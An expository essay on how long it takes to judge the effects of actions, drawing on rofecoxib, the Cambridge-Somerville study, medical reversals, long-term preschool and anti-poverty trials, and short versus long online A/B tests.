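The first strong evidence of harm came early, from Merck's VIGOR trial. It compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut, as Merck had hoped, but patients taking it had more heart attacks. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2.4-fold increase, while *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*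 reports a fivefold increase. The figures differ partly because analysts counted different events.

The trial had no placebo group, and its investigators suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, as aspirin does (*Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes the dispute). If so, the patients on rofecoxib had a normal number of heart attacks and those on naproxen had unusually few. The trial showed how the rofecoxib patients would have fared on naproxen, but the dispute was about how they would have fared on neither drug. The investigators' explanation was unlikely, because naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for a fivefold difference, far more than aspirin does.

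In February 2001, the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems with rofecoxib, but it required only new precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The dispute ended with APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial in which Merck was testing whether the drug prevents growths in the bowel. Of the 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other events caused by blood clots. Merck then withdrew the drug.

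Merck had a financial reason to prefer the more favorable interpretation of VIGOR, and a great deal of control over the evidence. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents from later lawsuits showed that the published report of another Merck trial had left out some participants' deaths. The report's first author said that Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial, and wrote the first draft.

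Ordinary doctors would have had difficulty noticing the problem. In British records, rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure were 74 years old on average, and 43% had a history of heart or artery disease. When such a patient has a heart attack, a doctor has no particular reason to blame a painkiller. Regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, but Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

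They then tested whether British medical records could have revealed the harm sooner. In one analysis, they matched 3,218 users who had one of these events with 10,745 who had not. Over the whole period, the risk was 18% higher in current users than in past users (95% confidence interval 8% to 29%). With only the data available after two years, the estimated increase was 48%, but it could have been due to chance. After three years, the estimate was 46%, and there were enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation.

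The second analysis compared patients with themselves, checking whether they were more likely to be taking rofecoxib in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. The result was statistically significant after two years, less than half the time Merck took to withdraw the drug. But this method exaggerates the risk while a drug is becoming more popular, because people are then more likely to be taking it in any later period. That may be why the estimated risk was fourfold after two years but only 1.83-fold over the whole period. The researchers also knew which drug and illness to look at, which nobody knew for certain in 2001.

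The 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients in APPROVe would amount to 1.3 million worldwide if every user had faced the same risk. That figure is probably too high, because many people take painkillers only briefly, and the British records show no clear increase in risk during the first three months of continuous use.

### The boys who remembered it fondly

In the 1930s, the Harvard physician Richard Clarke Cabot started the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to test whether a friendly adult could keep boys out of trouble. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes the study's design. Psychologists rated 650 boys from working-class areas of two Massachusetts cities on 142 characteristics and sorted them into 325 similar pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would have a counsellor. For an average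 of five and a half years, counsellors visited their boys about twice a month, tutored them, took them on trips and advised their families. The other boys received no special services. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs in 1942, and the programme ended in 1945.

*Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 1948, 96 boys with counsellors and 92 without had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 boys with counsellors and 95 without had been convicted of a serious crime. Neither difference was statistically significant, so an official who had waited eleven years would have concluded that the programme neither helped nor harmed the boys.

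The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in the 1970s, when they were in their forties. *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978) reported that those who'd had counsellors had worse outcomes for crime, health, early death and work. Further searching located 98% of the men. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) then reported that 42% of the men who'd had counsellors, and 32% of the others, had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression.

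Yet about two thirds of the men who'd had counsellors thought the project had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics. Some told McCord's assistant that they would have gone to prison without it, as the assistant recalls in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*. They were sincere, but they couldn't know how their lives would have gone otherwise. McCord had also expected benefits, and the results surprised her so much that she repeated the analysis from scratch. She received hostile phone calls over the findings, and people shouted at her in public (Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback*).

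The evidence of harm is weaker than its fame suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from about 2 to 18 points. McCord examined many outcomes, which made it more likely that some would look bad by chance. The finding on repeat offending applied only to men with at least one conviction. The boys without counsellors also started out slightly better off on 19 of 20 characteristics.

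The latest follow-up, 72 years after the programme ended, covered deaths. By then 88% of the men had died, and Welsh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups, which they took as a sign that the harm had not persisted. But the number of deaths is a poor test when nearly everyone has died, because the two groups are bound to end up alike. How early the men died is more informative. At any given age, the death rate was an estimated 18% higher among those who'd had counsellors, but the confidence interval ran from 2% lower to 41% higher, which is consistent with either no effect or a serious one.

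Nobody knows what caused the harm. McCord at first suspected that the counsellors had raised hopes that were not met later in life. She later found that much of the damage was among boys who had gone to summer camps, where they may have picked up bad habits from each other. But the counsellors had chosen which boys to send, and may have picked those who were already likely to get into trouble.

### How often new drugs turn out to have hidden risks

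Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (Healio, 2017). Because the study wasn't limited to famous cases, it can show how common late harms are. After a median of 11.7 years, 32% of the drugs had been withdrawn for safety reasons, received a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or been the subject of a public safety communication. The median time from approval to the first of these events was 4.2 years.

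Most of these drugs were still worth using. The FDA added 61 boxed warnings and issued 59 communications, but only three drugs left the market for safety reasons. A warning often means that doctors should monitor patients or avoid giving the drug to certain people. The median delay probably understates how long harms take to show, because it leaves out drugs that had not yet had their first safety event. An earlier study, which *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* summarises, covered 25 years and counted only boxed warnings and withdrawals. It estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of one or the other in that time, and found that half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years.

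*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 new cancer drugs (69%) that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This count is broader than Downing and colleagues' because it includes every new entry in the "warnings and precautions" part of the label. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had the kinds of event that Downing and colleagues counted: six received boxed warnings, four were the subject of safety communications and two were withdrawn. That share may rise, because these drugs had been on sale for less time than those in the earlier study.

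Following a drug's users after approval is not enough to judge its harms without a comparison group. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examines 24 studies that companies had to run after their drugs went on sale. In one, 40% of patients had a medical problem while taking the drug. None of the studies had a comparison group, so they can't show how many of those patients would have had the same problem without the drug.

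### A day to act, decades to judge

A doctor can prescribe a drug in minutes. However fast the doctor works, judging the prescription requires waiting for any harm to develop, for enough cases to accumulate, and for somebody to compare them with the right group.

Some of the delay in detecting harm is avoidable. For DES, a typical case took about 14 years to appear, and closer monitoring would not have shortened that. Rofecoxib's harm developed much faster, and most of the delay in detecting it came from having too few cases and no placebo group. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, nobody checked on the men between 1956 and 1975, so the differences may have been visible years before McCord found them.

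While some people wait to judge an action's outcome, others keep taking the same action. Rofecoxib gained an average of about 15 million users for each year it was on sale, so even a year's delay exposed many more people to it. With DES, stopping its use could not prevent all future cancer cases. A girl whose mother took it while pregnant in 1970 was still a baby when Herbst's group published their finding, and she would not reach the typical age of diagnosis until the mid-1980s.

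### False alarms

Looking harder for late harms will also produce false alarms. Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 combinations of a drug and an illness, and the drug really causes the illness in 10 of them. A test that catches 80% of real harms and wrongly flags 5% of harmless combinations will raise 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. If the regulator banned every drug it flagged, patients would lose many good medicines.

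Critics of precautionary regulation believe that governments often regulate risks that aren't real, and that this kills off new technologies (Cambridge Network). The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) mostly collects cases in which people ignored warnings that turned out to be right, and those cases can't show how often warnings are wrong. But in one chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) reviewed 88 alleged cases of regulating a risk that wasn't real. They accepted only four as false alarms: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, and the responses to saccharin, food irradiation and a fungus that attacked maize. They classed most of the others as real risks, as still undecided, or as alarms that had never led to regulation.

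This is useful evidence against the claim that false alarms dominate regulation, but 4 in 88 is not the rate of false alarms, because the cases came from critics' complaints rather than a random sample of regulations, and some of the undecided ones may yet turn out to be false alarms. A risk can also be real but too small to justify the cost of regulating it. Meynen (2013), in a review also called *Late lessons from early warnings*, praises the agency's report but objects that it treats hazards one by one in separate chapters.

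Hansen and Tickner also left out alarms that no government acted on, and most of the regulator's 50 false alarms should end up in that group. An alarm is a reason to run a better study, but not necessarily a reason for a ban. If the regulator retested all 58 flagged combinations on new patients, with the same error rates, it would flag about 6 of the 8 real harms again, but only 2 or 3 of the false alarms. Retesting works well when the harm appears quickly or when old records already cover it. If the harm takes 15 years to develop and nobody has kept records, the second study will also take 15 years.

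## How often are positive findings reversed?

A reversal is a later finding that an action first judged beneficial has no benefit or does harm. It can happen because the first result was wrong or because the benefit didn't last. Suppose the apple grower runs a trial and finds that the fertilised trees bear more fruit than the others in the second year but not in the tenth. A late frost may have happened to hit more of the unfertilised trees in that second spring. Or the fertiliser may have helped at first, and the benefit wore off as salts built up in the soil. To find out, the grower could fertilise a new set of trees and count the apples after two years. If they again bear more than unfertilised trees, the fertiliser works but only for a while.

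A larger trial would have kept the frost from misleading the grower, but it would not have helped with the salts, which take years to build up however many trees are planted.

### How many positive findings are false?

Suppose a government tests 100 programmes, of which 10 work. Each trial has 80% power, so on average the trials detect 8 of the 10. Each trial also has a 5% chance of passing a programme that does nothing, so on average 4.5 of the other 90 also pass. Of the 12.5 positive findings, 4.5 are false, or 36%. If the trials are smaller and have only 30% power, they detect 3 of the programmes that work but still pass 4.5 of those that don't, so 60% of the positive findings are false.

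In general, if a share $\pi$ of the programmes work, $\alpha$ is the chance that a useless programme passes and $1-\beta$ is the power, the false share of positive findings is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi)+(1-\beta)\pi}.$$

The share of positive findings that are false depends on how many of the tested programmes work, which nobody knows in advance. A 5% significance level is often misread as meaning that 5% of positive findings are false. If 50 of 100 tested programmes worked, trials with 80% power and a 5% significance level would produce an average of 40 true positives and 2.5 false ones, so about 6% of the positive findings would be false.

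As with false alarms about drugs, retesting removes most of the mistakes. If the government tests its 12.5 apparent successes again with 80% power, only about 3% of those that pass both times are false. But this assumes that errors in the two trials are independent. If both studies compare people who chose a treatment with people who didn't, an error in the first is likely to recur in the second.

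Small trials also exaggerate the effects they correctly detect. When a trial has 30% power, the true effect is only about 1.44 standard errors, but an estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. Every positive result therefore overstates the effect by at least 36%, and the average one overstates it by about 80%. With 80% power, the average positive result overstates the effect by about 13%. An official who repeats a small successful trial should expect a smaller effect the second time, even if the programme works as well as before.

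### What happened to famous medical findings

In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, Ioannidis (2005) checked how well influential findings had held up. The sample was 49 studies of treatments or preventive measures, published between 1990 and 2003 and each cited more than 1,000 times. In 45 of them, the researchers had concluded that the treatment worked. Ioannidis then looked for later studies that were larger or better controlled.

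Later research contradicted 7 of the 45 findings (16%). For another 7, the effect proved to be short-lived, limited to certain settings, or at most half as large as first reported. Researchers replicated 20 findings, and 11 remained largely unchallenged. Later research contradicted or weakened 14 of the other 34 (41%).

Later research contradicted or weakened the findings of 5 of the 6 studies without random assignment, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. As expected, those 9 trials tended to be smaller, with a median of 624 people compared with 2,165 for the other randomised trials. In one trial with 200 patients, an antibody seemed to almost halve deaths from a type of blood poisoning. A later trial with 2,199 patients found 11% more deaths among those who received it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

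When Ioannidis checked, subsequent studies had contradicted the findings or found smaller effects for 8 of the 23 randomised trials published by 1995, but for only 1 of the 16 published after that. The newer trials were larger, but there had also been less time to challenge them, so any count of reversals is provisional.

Fame doesn't seem to explain the results. Ioannidis also chose 49 less-cited studies from the same journals and years, 38 of which had positive findings. Later research contradicted 2 of these and found weaker effects for 8, a combined 26%, compared with 31% for the famous studies. But both groups came from leading journals, so neither is a fair sample of medical research.

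### Hormones and heart disease

The most consequential contradiction concerned hormone therapy after menopause. In 1991, the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 48,470 women, reported that those taking hormones had a 44% lower risk of coronary heart disease. A randomised trial of 875 women supported this in 1995, finding that hormones improved cholesterol and other surrogate markers for heart disease. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Flip-Flop Medicine*, millions of women were encouraged to start the therapy because of the 1991 result.

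The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to a combination of oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo. In 2002 the investigators reported that the hormones had raised the risk of coronary events by 29%. Each year there were about 37 events per 10,000 women on hormones and 30 per 10,000 on placebo. At those rates, a physician with 100 patients on the therapy would have seen about one extra event every 14 years, so clinical experience could not have settled the question.

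The usual explanation for the original finding is that women who chose to take hormones were healthier and better off than women who didn't. The surrogates failed because researchers found that hormones improve cholesterol and wrongly inferred that they would prevent heart attacks. As Ioannidis points out, nobody refuted the cholesterol finding. Only two of the highly cited studies relied on typical surrogates, and later research contradicted both.

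A second study can be larger or randomised and still be wrong, and Ioannidis warns that two studies of the same treatment often enrol different kinds of people. Women in the Women's Health Initiative were 63 on average, and many were years past menopause, whereas the nurses had mostly started hormones around menopause. Researchers still debate whether the therapy affects younger women's hearts differently. The trial reversed the case for one use of the therapy, preventing chronic disease, but hormones do prevent some fractures and relieve hot flushes. A 2015 review found no effect on deaths from all causes.

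People can also be slow to accept a reversal. Tatsioni (2007) studied how researchers continued to defend three supposed benefits after strong evidence had contradicted them: vitamin E for the heart, beta-carotene against cancer and oestrogen against Alzheimer's disease. An overseer who pays for a second study may still have trouble getting people to act on its results.

### Is 40% of medicine wrong?

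The highest reversal rate in this debate is 40%. For *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) read ten years of articles in the New England Journal of Medicine and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of these (40%), the practice was no better than a lesser one, such as an older treatment or no treatment. Another 138 reaffirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

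The 363 articles covered only practices that somebody had decided to test, so the research company Advisory Board (2013) was wrong to report this result as evidence that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. Two later studies used the same approach in other journals. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered general medicine, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. The rate changes a great deal with the sample and the denominator.

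| | Reversals | Share of all studies of a medical practice | Share of studies of established practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal, 2001–2010 | 146 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 396 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 64 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |

The last column is the better guide to how established practices fare when researchers test them, since a trial of a new practice can't reverse anything. But it isn't a rate for medicine as a whole, because nobody has tested a random sample of medical practices. Researchers are more likely to test a practice if they already doubt it. Nobody runs trials of setting broken bones, for example. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. Both of these raise the figure. On the other hand, some practices haven't been tested because their defenders are sure of them,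 and those could be worse than average.

Some of the reversals are also uncertain. Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched for systematic reviews of their 396 practices. Reviews supported the reversal for 53% of the practices and were inconclusive for 28%, while 20% had no review. One of their examples of a reversal is yearly breast cancer screening for women in their forties. In a trial of 160,921 women, those offered screening had a 17% lower risk of dying of breast cancer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, so the trial did not rule out a benefit. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening every two years from age 40.

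Other reversals are clearer, and some depended on a long follow-up. The FDA approved an implant for a type of eye inflammation in 2005. A trial compared it with drugs that act on the whole body, and after seven years the patients with implants had worse eyesight. That result came out in 2017, 12 years after the approval.

### When the first study was right

A treatment's benefit can fade after a trial has measured it correctly, as happened with the AIDS drug zidovudine. In a trial of people with HIV but no symptoms, the drug reduced the risk of disease progression by 60% in the first year, but the benefit had disappeared after 18 months. A later analysis of several trials also found that the benefit declined, so Ioannidis concludes that the first report had not exaggerated the short-term effect. He still counts it among the 14 findings that later research contradicted or weakened, so that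 total includes both initial errors and effects that faded over time.

Social programmes offer more examples because researchers have followed some participants for decades. One is Tennessee's state pre-kindergarten (pre-K) programme for four-year-olds from low-income families. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites had more applicants than places, so researchers had places offered at random. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) reports on 2,990 of these children up to sixth grade, when most pupils are 11 or 12.

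At the end of the pre-K year, the children who had attended did considerably better on tests of early skills, especially literacy. By the end of kindergarten, most of the advantage had disappeared. The table shows how receiving an offer affected scores on later state tests, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that the children with an offer did worse.

| | Third grade | Sixth grade |
|---|---|---|
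| Reading or English | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| Science | −0.10 | −0.13 |

All of these except third-grade reading are statistically significant. They understate the effect of attending pre-K, because 34% of the children without an offer attended anyway and 13% of those with one never did. Adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that attending lowered sixth-grade mathematics scores by 0.33 standard deviations. Children with an offer were also more likely to have broken school rules by sixth grade (23% against 19%) and to receive special education (12% against 8%).

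The early gain was probably real. A separate study of a representative sample of Tennessee's pre-K classrooms compared children who had just finished pre-K with slightly younger ones who were about to start. It also found gains, and they compared well with those in more than a dozen other states. But this method can't measure long-run effects, because the younger children attend pre-K too, so within a year there is no comparison group.

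Durkin and colleagues have a better explanation for why the pre-K children's lead faded than for why they then fell behind. Pre-K classes tend to teach skills with a ceiling, such as the 26 letters of the alphabet. Other children learn them in kindergarten, so the lead can't last. The researchers speculate that the pre-K children fell behind because large classes of four-year-olds need so much control by adults that the children practise less self-control. They ruled out later school and teacher quality as the cause, because it was similar for both groups.

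The sixth-grade results for Tennessee's pre-K programme appeared in 2022, late for anyone who wanted to act on them, because the state had already changed the programme. Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* reports that the first round of research contributed to a 2016 law meant to improve the classes.

### The opposite pattern in Boston

Boston's public preschools also used lotteries to break ties between applicants. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2021) followed more than 4,000 four-year-olds who had applied between 1997 and 2003. Attending had no detectable effect on state test scores in any tested grade from third to tenth. Studies of later applicants had found gains during the preschool year that were no longer detectable in elementary school.

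Preschool raised the share of children who went to college straight after high school by 8 percentage points, from 46%. It also raised high school graduation by 6 points and reduced suspensions and juvenile incarceration. An official who judged the programme by test scores would have concluded that its benefits had faded out. The effect on ever enrolling in college was smaller, at 5.4 points, so some of the children who went straight to college because of preschool would have enrolled later without it. The estimates for finishing college were positive but imprecise, partly because the youngest applicants hadn't yet had time to graduate.

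Children in Tennessee and Boston also had different alternatives to the programs being studied. In Tennessee, researchers interviewed parents of children who didn't attend, and most of those children were cared for at home. In a later Boston lottery, Durkin and colleagues note, 72% of the children who missed their first choice attended another of the city's preschools. Because both preschool programs and the alternatives to them vary, we can't treat Boston's result as a forecast for Tennessee.

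### Moving house, starting a trade and killing worms

Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment of the 1990s, entered 4,604 families in public housing into a lottery for housing vouchers. One group of winners could use the vouchers only in neighbourhoods with little poverty. Ten to 15 years later, adults who had been offered vouchers had better mental health than those who had not, but they earned no more and their children did no better on tests. Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz then used tax records to follow the children into their twenties. In 2016 they reported that moving to a low-poverty neighbourhood had raised earnings by about $3,500 a year, or 31%, among those who were under 13 when their families entered the lottery. For older children, the estimated effect was negative, though it could have been due to chance.

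The early evaluators hadn't made a mistake. The children who gained most were too young to have earnings, and test scores showed no sign of the gains to come. Even later, an average over all the children would have hidden the benefit, because the younger children gained and the older ones lost.

In 2008, Uganda's government gave groups of young people, chosen at random from those eligible, about $400 per member to train in a skilled trade and buy tools. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez found that the grants had raised earnings by 38% after four years, but after nine years recipients and non-recipients earned about the same. Recipients still owned more and were more likely to practise a skilled trade, but non-recipients had raised their incomes through casual work and small businesses.

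This is fade-out in the treatment effect, but it can happen without anyone becoming poorer. Pedro (2026), in *Can Better Education Make an Earlier Advantage Look Smaller?*, draws the same distinction for preschool, prompted by a new American study by Kaitlyn Mumma and colleagues. An early advantage may shrink because the children who had it lose ground, or because good primary schools help the others catch up. The difference between the groups is the same in either case, so an evaluator also has to look at how each group's level changed. Total earnings matter too, because young Ugandans who earned more for several years still received that extra income, even if the programme had no effect on their earnings in the ninth year.

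The longest of these studies comes from Kenya, where a charity began giving deworming drugs to primary school pupils in 1998. It reached some of the 75 schools two or three years before others. Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported in 2004 that treatment reduced school absences. Twenty years after the programme began, Joan Hamory and colleagues found that people from the early schools consumed 14% more and earned 13% more per hour than those from the later schools.

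Critics doubt these results for several reasons. A 2015 reanalysis found errors in the original study's estimates of how far the benefits spread to nearby schools. Cochrane's reviews of deworming trials found that treating all children in an area had little or no effect on their weight, blood or school performance, which makes it hard to see how the pills could have raised adult earnings. The organisers also assigned schools to groups from an alphabetical list instead of at random. The gain in consumption was significant only at the 10% level. Defenders reply that worms were unusually common in that part of Kenya, so trials elsewhere treated many children who had little to gain.

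The alphabetical list is a minor problem, since the order of schools' names is unlikely to affect children's later incomes. The lack of a second long trial is more serious. One borderline result is weak evidence for an effect that seemed unlikely beforehand, as the false-positive arithmetic shows. Repeating the study would help, but it would take another 20 years. Deworming is cheap enough that it could still be worth funding.

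### Would an early measure have told them apart?

Researchers hope that an early benefit will persist, but it can also fade out or change sign. In other cases, a benefit emerges late, after early measurements have found little. The five programmes don't each fit neatly into one of these categories, because a programme's category depends on which outcome researchers follow.

| Programme | Early result | Later result | Pattern |
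|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee pre-K | Higher test scores after one year | Lower scores in third and sixth grade | Change of sign |
| Boston pre-K | Gains in preschool, gone by elementary school | College enrolment up 8 points | Fade-out in scores, late emergence in college enrolment |
| Moving to Opportunity | No gain in children's test scores | Earnings up 31% for those who moved young | Late emergence |
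| Uganda's grants | Earnings up 38% at four years | No difference in earnings at nine years | Fade-out in earnings, persistence in assets |
| Kenyan deworming | Better school attendance (disputed) | Consumption up 14% at 20 years | Persistence (disputed) |

An evaluator could not have predicted the later results from the direction of the early effects. Tennessee, Boston and Uganda all showed early gains but had three different long-term results, while Moving to Opportunity showed almost no early effect. The size of the early effect was no better a guide. Uganda's 38% gain was large, on an outcome that mattered in itself, and it still disappeared. An evaluator can't predict from a difference between groups in one year what will happen to the comparison group over the next five years.

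Behaviour is a more promising early measure. Gray-Lobe and colleagues argue that Boston's results fit earlier evidence that discipline and similar outcomes predict adult success better than test scores in the later school years do. Discipline would at least have distinguished the two preschool programmes, since it improved in Boston and worsened in Tennessee. But most of Boston's evidence on discipline comes from high school, ten or more years after preschool, so it is early only compared with college. Two programmes are also far too few to test the idea.

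Prentice's criterion would lead us to expect a further difficulty. Durkin and colleagues cite a study in which children with more self-control became healthier and richer adults. They add that nobody knows whether self-control produced by a programme brings the same benefits as self-control that develops on its own. Children who are naturally self-controlled may have other advantages that a class can't supply.

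Durkin and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Drew Bailey and others that programmes should aim at skills which teaching can change, which later learning depends on, and which children would not acquire anyway. The last condition is useful because an evaluator can consider it before any long-run results exist. An evaluator who applied it would have had reason to expect that a lead in knowing the alphabet would not last, since nearly every child learns the alphabet, and might also have asked whether young Ugandans without grants would eventually find another way to pay for tools. But the condition only helps to predict fade-out, so it would not have helped an evaluator predict that Tennessee's children would fall behind or that Boston's would go to college.

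Tennessee may yet provide a better test. Its pre-K children have now reached college age, and researchers have collected their graduation records and test scores through high school, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* (2021). The grant ended in June 2025, but the institute's project page lists only the sixth-grade study. If children offered a pre-K place went to college at a higher rate than those who weren't, despite their lower scores, that would strengthen the case against judging preschool by school tests, while a lower rate would suggest that the sixth-grade results were an early sign of lasting harm.

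### Which programmes get a long follow-up?

The table can't show how often programmes' effects change sign, because the programmes in it weren't chosen at random. Researchers find it easier to raise money for a second follow-up when the first one found something, so programmes with disappointing early results often aren't studied again. Late benefits like those of Moving to Opportunity may therefore be more common than they appear in the published record. Late harms may be too, since the Cambridge-Somerville programme looked harmless in its early follow-ups.

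The same selection exaggerates fade-out. If researchers follow up only programmes with impressive first results, some of those results will have been partly luck, and the next measurement will tend to be lower even if the true effect is constant. This matters less where an independent study confirmed the early gain, as in Tennessee, or where the same participants' records show a steady decline, as with GAIN.

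Claims that effects emerge late need equal care. An evaluator who returns after 20 years can look at earnings, crime, health, marriage and many other outcomes. If the programme does nothing and the evaluator tests ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Durkin and colleagues describe a 2009 study of the federal Head Start programme that compared siblings who had and hadn't attended. It found benefits in adulthood even though the gains in test scores had faded. When other researchers followed the same families for longer, the benefits shrank, and for children who attended more recently the effects were mostly negative. Neither study had random assignment, so the changing results could reflect changes in the programme or in which sibling parents chose to send.

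*A Systematic Review of Research Designs* covers 120 reports on state and local pre-K programmes from 2000 to 2021, and finds that most came from studies without a valid comparison between children who attended and those who didn't.

Long follow-ups published in 2026 have not solved the problem. *New 20-year study proves pre-K impacts a child’s academic future* (Arean, 2026) describes research on 400,000 pupils in Miami-Dade County. Those who had attended pre-K in public schools did better through high school than those who had been in home-based childcare. But parents chose the childcare, and a large sample doesn't remove differences between the families. *Teaching Feelings at Age 4 Pays Off at 21, 20-Year Study Shows* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that preschool lessons on social and emotional skills are associated with greater well-being in young adulthood. This is encouraging for people who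 think test scores miss what preschool does best. But the result took about 17 years to measure, so a preschool that adopts the lessons now won't learn until the 2040s whether they worked for its own pupils.

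## Do short online experiments get the long-run effect right?

Internet companies test changes, such as a new way of ranking videos, by running randomised trials on their users, known as A/B tests. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 of these tests a year. Most last two weeks or less, although the companies care about revenue and user numbers over quarters or years. Occasionally a company keeps a test running for months, and its analysts can then compare the early result with the late one. These comparisons provide the best evidence that early results are usually enough to judge the long-run effect.

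### What the platforms' experts agree on

Companies publish few of these comparisons, so *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools what people inside the industry know. It draws on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The organisers drafted propositions beforehand, based on public evidence and their own experience. The participants discussed and revised them for eight hours, and continued to refine them afterwards.

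The paper's standard example is a change to a ranking algorithm. A company has seven days of data on clicks, comments and return visits, and wants to know how the change will affect the number of daily users six months later. Participants largely agreed that the sign of an effect rarely changes between the short run and the long run. The size changes more often. When Pinterest tested badges, for example, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

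Microsoft's experience was similar. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, looked for tests in which a statistically significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction as users got used to a feature, and found none. Significant effects more often grew in their original direction.

The participants have seen far more long tests than any outsider, so their agreement deserves weight. But they did not count reversals in a defined set of tests, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

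### Why the simplest predictor is hard to beat

The participants found that a surrogate index is often no better than a single early measurement of the metric a company cares about. For example, the company uses a change's effect on daily viewing in the first week to predict its effect over six months. Sigerson and colleagues call this early measurement an autosurrogate.

Using a metric's early results to predict its long-run value works partly because the long-run value is often an average over the whole period, including the first week. This method also avoids a common weakness of surrogates. An apple grower who relies on leaf growth has to assume that leaves lead to apples, but a company that uses early viewing to predict later viewing only has to assume that the effect will last.

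Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The early value of the target metric correlated most strongly with its long-run value, but it was also the least sensitive metric, meaning the least likely to show a statistically significant change during the test. The researchers combined other metrics into predictors that were eight times as sensitive.

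Low sensitivity matters because claims about reversals usually concern only statistically significant effects. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, studied 307 tests and found the best way to combine three early metrics. The combination's measured effect had an estimated correlation of $\rho = 0.30$ with the true long-run effect. If the effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that the two have the same sign is

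$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

which is about 60%. That is only a little better than tossing a coin, but it covers every test, and the combined metric changed significantly in only 18% of them. Most of the wrong signs probably come from changes that made very little difference either way.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

The most systematic public comparison comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 tests of the company's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups in all. For each group, it used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict that outcome's daily average over 63 days. The prediction led to the same conclusion as the full 63 days of data in about 95% of cases.

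The figure is high partly because most cases are easy, as with the conference reviewers who agreed on 94% of papers. Suppose Netflix launches every version with a significant benefit. The 14-day prediction identified 65% of the versions that Netflix would launch after 63 days, and 79% of the versions that passed on the 14-day prediction also passed at 63 days. So for every 100 versions worth launching, Netflix would miss 35 and wrongly launch about 17 if it relied on the prediction. If these 52 errors make up no more than 5% of all decisions, at most about 10% of the versions were worth launching. A company that never launched anything would therefore also have made the right decision at least 90% of the time.

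The errors were fairly harmless, however, because the prediction never favoured a version that proved significantly harmful at 63 days. But by the same arithmetic, it favoured at most about 87 versions, so by the rule of three the true rate of harmful launches could still be around 3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worth the missed opportunities, because Netflix could run up to four times as many tests and would need only 53% more to make up for the good versions it missed. This assumes that its engineers have enough equally good ideas to test.

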